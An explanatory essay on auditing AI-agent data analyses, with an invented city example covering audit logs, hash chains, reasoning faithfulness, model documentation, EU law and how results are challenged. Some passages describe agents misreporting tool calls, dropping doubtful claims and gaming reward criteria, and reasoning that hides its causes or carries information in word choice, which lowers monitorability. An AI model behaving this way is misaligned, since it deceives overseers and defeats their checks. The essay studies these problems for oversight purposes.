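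The argument holds for any reviewer, however capable, because it concerns missing information. But it applies only when the package contains no sign of the requirement. For example, if the city's report claimed that job training fails everywhere, a reviewer could object without seeing the plan, because data from one city can't support that claim.

### A test with AI judges

Waks and Glocker tested which faults reviewers can find without the plan. They built eight small study packages and altered a copy of each to contain one methodological fault. They showed the 16 packages, one at a time, to 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For each package, the model had to report a defect, report that the package was clean, or report that it could not decide.

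The eight altered packages produced 144 judgements. The models reported a defect in 104, declined to decide in 32 and failed to give a usable answer in 8. The results depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault in the altered package | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Configuration no longer matches the checksums of the approved version | 18 |
| Groups compared with unequal seeds, training budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
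| Broad claim based only on internal evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are missing from its manifest | 17 |
| Executed work differs from the approved work | 16 |
| File does not match its recorded checksum | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| Required results file is absent | 1 |

The models flagged 101 of 108 cases of the first six faults, which left a visible contradiction or an incomplete list in the package. They flagged 3 of 36 cases of the last two, where something was simply absent. A rule-based checker that had the approved plan caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms on the eight originals.

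The comparison can't show that rules are better than AI judges, because only the checker had the plan. The checker also applied a rule written for the fault in each package, while the judges had to search for any fault. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this and propose a comparison in which both get the same information, but they haven't run it. A language model given the plan might have caught all eight faults too.

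The judges' prompt described all eight kinds of fault, including an undeclared split and a missing results file, so the high scores may overstate what models would find without a list. The prompt also told the models that "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect" and to abstain when a package lacked the information to decide, so a model that abstained on a missing file was arguably following instructions. No model called an altered package clean, but the models also called the originals clean in only 74 of 144 judgements and abstained in 63.

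Waks and Glocker also wrote the packages, the faults and the correct answers. All eighteen models judged the same eight faults, so the 144 judgments are not independent tests. The paper has not been peer reviewed. The argument about identical packages is convincing without the pattern, so I would treat the pattern as an illustration of it.

### Counting the runs that are missing

Missing runs matter a great deal when runs are easy to repeat. Waks and Glocker give the example of a study that plans 24 runs, of which 20 succeed. A reviewer who sees only the 20 may find them entirely consistent. If the plan fixed the number at 24 in advance, the record has to account for the other four, whether they crashed, timed out or never started. A retry counts as another attempt at the same planned run, so an agent can't increase the total by repeating the runs that failed.

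The plan should say how to treat missing results, since a crash caused by a power cut is different from one caused by awkward data. Not every average has to be divided by 24. The city's total of 12 runs is informative because the city fixed it before the first run.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, distinguish two questions that a reviewer might confuse here. One is coverage, meaning whether the records include every planned run. The other is sufficiency, meaning whether the records contain enough to work out if a particular claim is true. They define sufficiency as follows. Evidence *E* is sufficient for a claim *c* if, for any two possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

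φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ *c*(τ₁) = *c*(τ₂)

Here φ_E(τ) is the evidence left by run τ, and *c*(τ) is the true answer to the claim for that run. The condition requires that two runs that leave the same evidence have the same answer. Suppose the city's log keeps only the number of records before and after cleaning. A run that dropped 600 people without an address and a run that dropped 600 people at random would leave identical logs. The log is therefore insufficient for any claim about who was excluded, however it is analyzed later.

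Zhu and Chang of Blossom AI tested coverage on 30 simulated sales between AI buyers and sellers. They signed a list of the 30 sales before any model ran, then withheld the last of the final records. The other 29 were intact and formed an unbroken chain, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong. But the list had 30 entries, so the checker returned "inconclusive" on coverage and blocked even a descriptive report of the results.

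This protection starts only when someone registers the list. A city could run its analysis ten times in private, choose the setup it liked, and then register a plan for a single run. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that their system can't detect runs kept out of it. They also held all the signing keys, so the test didn't show how well the method works when the parties distrust each other. Protecting the records against later alteration is a further problem.

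### What these records cost

Keeping the records can take very little computing time and storage. In Zhu and Chang's test, they added 0.021 per cent to the model's running time and took up 9.9 kilobytes per sale, so 10,000 sales would need about 100 megabytes. The test used a small model and a single simulated hotel market, so the figures may not hold for an agent that works for six hours and produces large files.

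Deciding what to record is probably harder. According to Wang and colleagues, tracing individual words or tokens gives the finest detail but takes the most resources. Yin and colleagues would give most files only an identifier and a checksum, and reserve detailed evidence links for selected claims. For the city, that would mean full records for the 0.4, the exclusion and the discarded regressions, but not for every temporary file. Yin and colleagues consider the right level of detail the hardest open question, because each field has to decide which objects matter. Somebody also has to select the claims, and an agent that selected its own could leave out the doubtful ones.

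People also have to write rules that others can apply. Zhu and Chang gave their specification to a language model and asked it to predict the checker's verdict on 11 faults, and it got 3 right. They treat this result as exploratory because their original version of the test had failed and they tried only one model. Still, it suggests that their rules were clearer to them than to an outside reader.

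### Leaving room for exploration

An agent is useful partly because it can respond to what it finds. If it discovered that the 600 addresses had disappeared when the city changed databases, the city would want it to change its approach. A plan that fixed every step in advance would prevent this.

Waks and Glocker reply that the plan should set rules for adapting the analysis without fixing every step in advance. It can list the decisions that may depend on the data, the options the agent may try, when the agent must stop and which changes need new approval. The city might let the agent run at most 30 regressions and treat missing addresses in three listed ways, provided that it reports all three results. If the agent found a fourth treatment that it preferred, it could ask a named official to amend the plan, or use the treatment without an amendment and label the result exploratory, which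 would give the claim a lower status in the report.

This answers much of the objection in principle, but the plan is hard to write. A city official would probably miss many choices, as the fixed checklist for the referee data did, so the plan needs a default for anything it doesn't mention. An agent that asks by default may interrupt her constantly, while one that proceeds by default may make an important choice after seeing the data, without breaking any rule.

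The software for this is at an early stage. Waks and Glocker have implemented rules for admitting and retrying runs and used them in one test, but they have only specified the rules for stopping a run early. They also worry that if developers rewarded agents for claims that comply with their contracts, an agent could propose narrow studies that are easy to complete, such as one limited to people with complete records.

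The person who approves the plan can also make a mistake. If an official had agreed in advance to exclude everyone without a current address, the 0.4 would be consistent with the plan. The training provider would then have to challenge her decision, since the agent had done what she approved.

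## What audit trails and model documentation can prove

The official who approved the exclusion may later regret it, and the city keeps the log of her approval on its own server, so the training provider needs to know that nobody has edited the log before relying on it in a dispute. The provider may also want to know whether the agent's model tends to discard incomplete records, which nobody can learn from the log of a single run.

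An audit trail covers one run and consists of the trace plus records of approvals, versions and human interventions, kept so that an outsider can rely on it. Model documentation describes a model in general, including its intended uses and how the provider tested it.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Audit trail of the run | Documentation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Which records did the agent drop, and when? | Yes | No |
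| Did an official approve this? | Yes, if the software records approvals | No |
| Which model wrote the code? | Its name and version | What the provider discloses about that version |
| How often does the model make this kind of mistake? | No | Only if the provider tested something similar |
| What data did the provider train it on? | No | Usually in outline at most |
| Why did the model drop these people? | Only what it wrote at the time | No |
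| Was it right to drop them? | No | No |

To use an audit trail together with model documentation, the auditor needs the exact name of the model snapshot. If the trail contains only "gemini-flash-latest", she can't tell which model's documentation applies. She also needs the configuration, because the provider tested the model with particular prompts, tools and settings. A model that handled missing data well in those tests may handle it badly when a city tells it to use only complete records.

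*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log built around identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployed system. Each entry has fields for all three, so an auditor can retrieve every entry for one system between two dates. Besides individual runs, the log covers an organisation's choice of model and the testing, approval, release and later changes that follow.

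In one scenario described by Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was live, which prompt template it used and who had approved it. Many organisations would have to search configuration files and email threads for this. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that records approvals and waivers in the same log as technical events. They published a small program to demonstrate the idea, but they report no test of whether it helps auditors.

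### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Their program protects the log with a hash chain. A hash is a checksum like the ones that identify the city's files. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

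Suppose the city's log has five entries. The hashes below are invented and shortened, since programs usually write a SHA-256 hash as 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens file A, 8,000 records | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | Official approves the plan | 7c1e | b04d |
| 3 | Script drops 600 people with no current address | b04d | 52fa |
| 4 | Regression on 7,400 people gives 0.4 | 52fa | e913 |
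| 5 | Agent writes the report | e913 | 0a68 |

After the dispute begins, someone changes entry 3 to "Script drops 600 duplicate records". The auditor's checking program recomputes every hash from the top. Entries 1 and 2 match. For entry 3, the program hashes the new wording together with b04d and gets, say, 91c7, but the log has 52fa, so it reports a mismatch.

A more careful forger would also replace 52fa with 91c7. Entry 3 then passes, but entry 4 still has 52fa as its previous hash, so the mismatch moves there. If the forger corrects that as well, entry 4's own hash changes and no longer matches the previous hash in entry 5. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every hash from entry 3 to the last entry.

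### What the chain misses

Anyone who can write to the whole file can rebuild the chain in a fraction of a second, because the hash function is public and this chain uses no secret key. The rebuilt chain passes every internal check but ends in a different hash, perhaps d77b instead of 0a68. If the city gave 0a68 to someone outside its control on the day of the run, the auditor can compare the two hashes and see that the log has changed. The city could do this by sending the hash to the training provider with the report.

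An outside copy also protects against deletions from the end of the log, which an auditor can't detect by recomputing the chain alone. If someone deletes the last of five entries, the other four still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that an auditor who recomputes the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short.

A chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent ran ten regressions through a tool that the logger didn't cover, the log would be intact but would omit them. Zhu and Chang's signed list of planned runs can expose a missing run, but not a missing step within a run.

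A chain also preserves entries that were false when written. The software might record "official approves the plan" when anyone clicks a button. An intruder who controls the server can add false entries from then on, each with a valid hash.

As a partial remedy, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes hardware-rooted attestation, in which a protected hardware component measures the software writing the log. The hardware maker vouches for the component, and an outsider checks the measurement. The paper compares an organisation's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight data recorder is more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Attestation could establish that the city ran the logging software it claims to have run, but not that the official read the plan before approving it.

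*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a different check, in which software intercepts an agent's tool calls and compares them with the calls the agent reports. A mismatch can reveal that the agent invented a call, left one out, or misreported the tool or the input.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that combines a hash chain with outside copies, and measured how well it works. For each action, it records eight things:

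- the action that the model proposed
- the safeguards that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had drawn on
- the versions of the code
- who delegated the task, if another agent did

For the city's exclusion step, the command would be the script that dropped the 600 people, the effects would include a file of 7,400 records, and the approval field would probably be empty. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend recording each approval with a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since anyone could type a name into a text field.

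The recorder chains these events and groups them into batches, usually of 100. It hashes the events in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the city only has to hand over that event's record and about seven other hashes, and can keep the other 99 events private. The recorder then combines the last hash of batch *t*, *M*ₜ, with the hash it published for the previous batch:

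*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

It publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, which neither the city nor the training provider can alter. Anchoring means publishing a hash where the log's owner can't change it. Each published hash depends on the one before, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two, and counted how often a checker noticed.

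| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions for different readers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain caught tampering at nine of the ten positions, which gives the 90 per cent. It missed tampering with the last event, which has no successor to expose the change. A forger who edited only that event would escape detection every time, so the 90 per cent is not a forger's chance of getting caught. The 100 per cent for batches assumes that the forger leaves the sealed hashes alone. Someone who can rebuild the chain can usually rebuild the batches too, which is why the outside copy matters so much.

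The recorder would hardly slow an agent that waits several seconds for each model response. Bindschaedler and colleagues give its overhead as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but their detailed results show that these totals include what an ordinary log needs, about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The recorder itself added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Sealing and signing each batch also took up to about 30 milliseconds.

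Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary network, or about $6,900 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected these fees from the computing work they measured on a test network. At the lower price, a run with 1,000 events would cost the city about two cents. Smaller batches cost more but leave an intruder less time to rewrite events before the recorder publishes their hash. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves 100 seconds.

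Most deployers don't need a blockchain for their audit trails. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping service may be cheaper for two parties who both trust it. A blockchain is useful when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safeguard checks returned 79 events, only one of which was relevant. A query on the recorder's safeguard field returned only that event. The team planted the incident and wrote the queries, and a mature logging product would probably do better than a plain text log. Most of the other tests also used simulated events, and the only real events were 38 from five coding runs.

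### Why written reasoning doesn't prove the cause

The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning formats vary between models, the reasoning may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. When a trace does include the reasoning, an auditor will naturally look there for an explanation.

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Suppose the city's trace contains the sentence "People without a current address cannot be verified, so I will remove them." If the log is sound, this is good evidence that the model wrote the sentence before it ran the script. It doesn't prove that the model removed people for that reason. The model might have removed them because the instructions included the phrase "complete records", or because deleting incomplete rows is common in the code it learned from.

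Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. One way to test this is to ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

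Models acknowledged 79 per cent of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36 per cent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The second case is somewhat similar to an agent reading its own notes from earlier in a run, so the agent's reasoning may not mention how much those notes influenced it.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 per cent of hints, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. An auditor therefore shouldn't read 69.7 per cent as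 the chance that a stated reason is true.

In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. The city should keep the reasoning text where it can, because the report alone may contain no sign of what influenced the agent.

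Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases on ordinary questions and recommends using the reasoning to flag unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes cases where the reasoning contains no false claim but leaves out so much that a reader couldn't predict the model's action from it.

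Sometimes a model has in effect settled on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) decoded the answers of two large models from their activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. On easy factual questions, they could identify the answer far earlier than a monitor that read only the text. On difficult questions, more of the written reasoning seemed to be part of working out the answer. Deciding to drop rows with missing values is probably closer to an easy question, so an agent's explanation of that decision may deserve less trust than its explanation of a difficult calculation.

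Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that several leading models wrote reasoning that a person could follow and that contained the steps needed to reach the answer. But reasoning can contain those steps and still omit the real cause. The sentence about verifying people, for example, is clear and would lead a human analyst to the same exclusion.

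Some newer models are harder to check by reading their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra has substantially lower monitorability than earlier models, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's tests also suggested that Astra's reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model's. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models.

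Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways for a model's written reasoning to be unfaithful. The model can settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It can need the extra text to work out the answer, even though the words don't describe the calculation. It can also hide information in its choice of words. Planted hints mainly test for the first, and no single test catches all three. No leading developer publishes results from a full set of tests.

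An auditor can test an agent's stated reason without determining what happened inside the model. If the agent wrote that it dropped people because nobody could verify them, she can add payroll records that do verify them and repeat the run several times. If the agent still drops them, the stated reason was probably not the main cause. If it keeps them, that is some evidence for the stated reason, although the new records may have changed the agent's behaviour in other ways.

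### From model cards to system cards

Model documentation helps reviewers judge how much to expect of a model before they look at any particular run. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, a page or two covering its intended uses, training and test data, known limitations, and accuracy for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs.

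That format suits a single-task program better than a language model that can write code, summarise case notes and choose a regression. Other researchers proposed datasheets for datasets, factsheets, and system cards, which also cover the software around a model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their major models, mainly to report tests of capabilities and risks. These cards can help an auditor. For instance, GPT-6 Astra's card gives good reason to put less weight on the reasoning text in an Astra trace.

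But the provider chooses the tests and usually runs them itself. Ojewale and colleagues add that a card describes the model at one moment, usually its release. The city's auditor would probably find nothing in the card about whether the model drops people with no current address.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 index covered some companies for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several questions stricter, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Still, some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used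 for training, but did not do so in 2025.

Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters for the city because a high score on a data-analysis test is weak evidence of skill if the model saw the answers in training.

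Developers publish less documentation for agents than for models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It has no information for 135 of its 240 safety entries (56 per cent), and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Almost all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer may find a long system card for the model and almost nothing about the product built around it.

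An agent's developer may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues asked the companies to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents built for a single field or for internal use, so a city that commissioned its own agent would have to ask the supplier for the documentation, preferably in the contract.

### Documentation and logs under the EU AI Act

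The EU's AI Act requires documentation and logging for high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and those that employers use to select staff.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the required contents, including the system's purpose and design, its data, how the provider tested it, its accuracy and its limitations. The provider must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. These duties don't give the training provider access to the documentation, and the Act's separate right to an explanation concerns decisions about individual people.

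Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, so a log that the city could edit might well satisfy Article 12.

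Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum of six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require otherwise. In the Act, "provider" includes anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, so a city that built its own high-risk agent on a hosted model could have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

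Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate documentation duties since August 2025.

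The city's analysis would probably not count as high-risk even after those dates, because it evaluates a training programme and isn't used to make decisions about anyone in the records. The same agent could fall under the high-risk rules if the city used it to decide which unemployed people qualify for a benefit. For the analysis behind the 0.4, there would be a proper log only if the city chose to keep one or if another law or a contract required it.

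### Keeping records and deleting personal data

Six months may not be long enough for a dispute. If the city ends the funding in January and the training provider objects in September, a log kept for only the minimum period is already gone. The city should therefore keep the log at least until the deadline for a challenge has passed and any open dispute has ended.

The city has to save the prompts and responses itself while the agent is working, because it normally can't consult the provider's logs to reconstruct a run. Providers keep these logs to detect misuse, and only for a limited time. In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation listed a retention period of up to 30 days by default, and Google's listed 55 days for the Gemini API. These periods may have changed since, and they can differ between contracts.

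But those prompts and responses may contain the names, addresses and work histories of 8,000 people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and in some circumstances lets people have their data erased. The log also contains data about the city's staff, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using such records as an excuse to monitor workers.

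They recommend recording metadata rather than full text, removing sensitive details and logging who consults the log. This works for many entries, because the auditor rarely needs a person's name and the city can use a code number instead, although the data remain personal as long as someone can link the number to the person. It works less well for the exclusion step, because a log that contains only "600 rows removed" does not show who those people were.

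Agent Flight Recorder handles this by storing the content in encrypted storage and putting a hash of each event's content in the chain, along with a few details such as the time and the tool. The system can use a different key for each event, so the city can give an auditor the keys to three events out of 1,000 without exposing the rest. If the city later destroys the content, the chain still passes every check, and the auditor can see that an event took place.

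Destroying the keys instead is difficult, because the recorder computes each event's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a single master key. If the city deleted only the event's key, the software could compute it again. To erase one event, the city would have to destroy both the batch key and the master key, and separately store the keys for everything it wants to keep. Even then, if the content was short and predictable, such as a name and "no current address", someone could discover the name by trying likely ones until the hash matched. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since that depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

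Deleting data also affects reproducibility. If the city deletes five people's records from its file, the file's checksum no longer matches the one in the log, and the saved code may return 0.41 instead of 0.40. The city should record the date of the deletion, the number of records and the new checksum, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a lawful deletion for tampering.

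## Challenging a result and getting it corrected

Even with a complete and untouched log, the training provider gets its funding back only if somebody accepts its objection, re-examines the analysis and changes the decision that relied on it.

### The steps of a challenge

A challenge that works goes through seven steps: notice, standing, access, grounds, reconsideration, a reasoned answer and correction.

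In its letter, the city should tell the provider that an agent chose the records and wrote the code. If the city mentions only "an evaluation", the provider has no reason to ask for prompts, discarded runs or a trace. The city should also name the official who approved the report and explain how to object and by what date.

Standing determines who may object. The provider lost its funding, so it clearly qualifies. The 600 people are in the records, but the city made no decision about them, and the people who would have taken the course next year aren't in the records. A strict rule would also exclude outsiders who spot a mistake. The city could accept reports of errors from anyone but guarantee a reasoned answer only to people with a stake in the result.

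The provider then needs access to the relevant part of the record, which for the exclusion is the script, the log entry, the other regressions and a description of the 600 people, with code numbers in place of names. The company that supplies the agent may claim that some of this is a trade secret, and courts have begun to rule on such claims.

Next, the provider has to say what is wrong and why it matters. It usually can't prove its case at this point, because the city holds most of the data. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) argues that whoever operates the AI system should bear the burden of proof. A workable version for the city would require the provider to give a specific reason to doubt the result, and the city then to show that the result still holds.

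The person who reconsiders the result needs to be able to read a regression and have the authority to change the report. A statistician without that authority can only recommend a change, and a manager who can't read the code will probably confirm whatever it produced. If nobody at the city meets both requirements, two people can reconsider the result together. Neither should be the official who approved the exclusion.

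The reviewer should answer each ground of the challenge separately, saying what she checked and what she found. A reply such as "We have reviewed the analysis and stand by it" gives the provider nothing to appeal against.

A correction has to reach every decision that relied on the result. A provenance record normally helps a reader trace the 0.4 back to the data. The city also needs to trace it forward to the funding decision, the press release, next year's budget and any other city that copied the conclusion.

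### Facts, data, method and scope

The grounds of a challenge affect who can judge it and what a correction looks like.

| Ground | Example | What could settle it | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The report describes a twelve-week course as a six-week one | A document | Change the sentence |
| Data | The agent left out 600 people, most of whom had moved for work | Other records and a rerun | Change the estimate |
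| Method | People who chose the training were already keener to find work than those in the comparison group | A statistician's judgement, often with a second analysis | Change the method or report a range |
| Scope | The analysis covers one year, but the report concludes that the course doesn't work | A comparison of the claim with the evidence | Narrow the claim |

A clerk can settle most challenges to facts. Challenges to method are harder because competent analysts often disagree about which method to use. The reviewer must check whether the agent's choice was defensible and whether the conclusion holds under other methods. Widely varying results across reruns can also be grounds for a challenge.

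The city may be tempted to treat an objection made on one ground as if it were made on another. For example, it could answer the objection about the 600 people by adding "this analysis covers people with a current address" to the report. That would make the report accurate about its scope but would not change the 0.4 or the funding decision.

### How 0.4 becomes 3.1

In the invented example, the log shows that 300 of the 600 excluded people took the training. The provider phones its graduates and finds that most of those it can reach moved away for a job. The city's files list only jobs with local employers, so the earlier runs that kept the 600 gave only 1.1 because they counted many of these graduates as unemployed.

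This is a good reason to reopen the analysis, but the provider can't calculate a new estimate because it has no information about the 300 people who did not take the training. If the city updated only the graduates' records, it would be comparing full information about one group with partial information about the other, and the training would look better than it was.

The reviewer therefore checks all 8,000 people against national payroll records. Among the 600, 246 of the 300 trained people had a job (82 per cent), compared with 137 of the 300 untrained people (about 46 per cent). Most of the 600 had indeed moved for work, and the difference between the two groups is about 36.3 points. For the other 7,400 people the estimate stays at 0.4. If everyone counts equally, the new estimate is

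(7,400 × 0.4 + 600 × 36.3) / 8,000 ≈ 3.1 percentage points

If the city would have kept the programme for a rise of 0.8 points, it now has to reconsider the funding. It should publish the new report and keep the old one visible, marked as superseded, so that anyone who relied on the 0.4 figure can see what changed. It should also search its other evaluations for the same filter, because the agent may also have dropped people without an address from a study of housing support, where leaving them out would matter even more.

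The 3.1 figure is also open to challenge. People who signed up for training may already have been more willing to move for a job, and payroll records can't show whether the training or that willingness explains the result. A rival provider could object to the method on these grounds, and the city would have to answer in the same way.

### Accounts of contestability

Researchers disagree about when people should be able to object, and to what. Hirsbrunner and colleagues review the main accounts. In 2019, Marco Almada called a system contestable by design if its builders let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention in an automated decision. He also wanted people to be able to contest a system's assumptions and design choices before it does any harm.

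An early challenge could have saved the city a lot of trouble. If the provider had seen a plan that excluded everyone without a current address, it would probably have objected at once, because it knew that its graduates moved. But an agent makes many choices that no plan lists, so people also need a way to object afterwards.

Lyons and colleagues focus on that later stage. They want a policy that sets out what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what type of review applies. After a decision, their procedure provides notice of the decision and of the right to contest it, an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge and, finally, a review. The seven steps above are similar but add access to the record and the correction of later decisions. Both matter more when the result is an analysis that several decisions may rely on.

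Alfrink and colleagues (2022) cover the whole life of a system, from the first business case to monitoring after release. They distinguish features of the system, such as explanations and a way to request human review, from practices around it, such as quality checks and third-party oversight. Kaminski and Urban (2021) are lawyers and classify the rights themselves. A contestation rule sets out the details in advance, while a contestation standard leaves them to later decision-makers. Either can be purely procedural or can also specify substantive grounds for a challenge. The city could write any of the four:

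| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | "Providers may object within 60 days, and the city will answer within 30" | "Providers may contest an evaluation" |
| Substantive | The same deadlines, plus "the city will withdraw a finding that left out relevant records" | "Providers may contest an evaluation that is inaccurate or unfair" |

The substantive rule is the most useful to a small provider because the provider would know what it has to show and when to expect an answer. A standard can adapt to mistakes nobody foresaw, but it lets the city choose the procedure after the dispute has started.

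Hirsbrunner and colleagues object that accounts like these focus too much on individual systems and the people who design them. They describe contestation as a social practice that exists only where people know how to challenge a result, share some idea of what counts as a legitimate objection and work in organisations that tolerate challenges. An objection form is useless to a provider whose staff can't read the log. Some of the most important challenges come from inside an organisation and follow no procedure, for example when a city employee notices the missing 600 and tells a journalist. Other challengers reject the use of AI altogether, an option that a designer who wants the system to succeed is unlikely to offer.

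The criticism is persuasive, although it rests on theory and on the researchers' experience in projects such as one on AI for the German police. They acknowledge that people have rarely been observed contesting AI systems in use. The criticism doesn't make formal procedures less necessary. Without them, only providers with friends at city hall would get a hearing. The city could set a formal procedure and pay for an independent statistician to help challengers use it.

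### Legal rights to challenge a result

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

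In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR broadly. The German company SCHUFA had calculated a person's credit score, and a bank had refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else.

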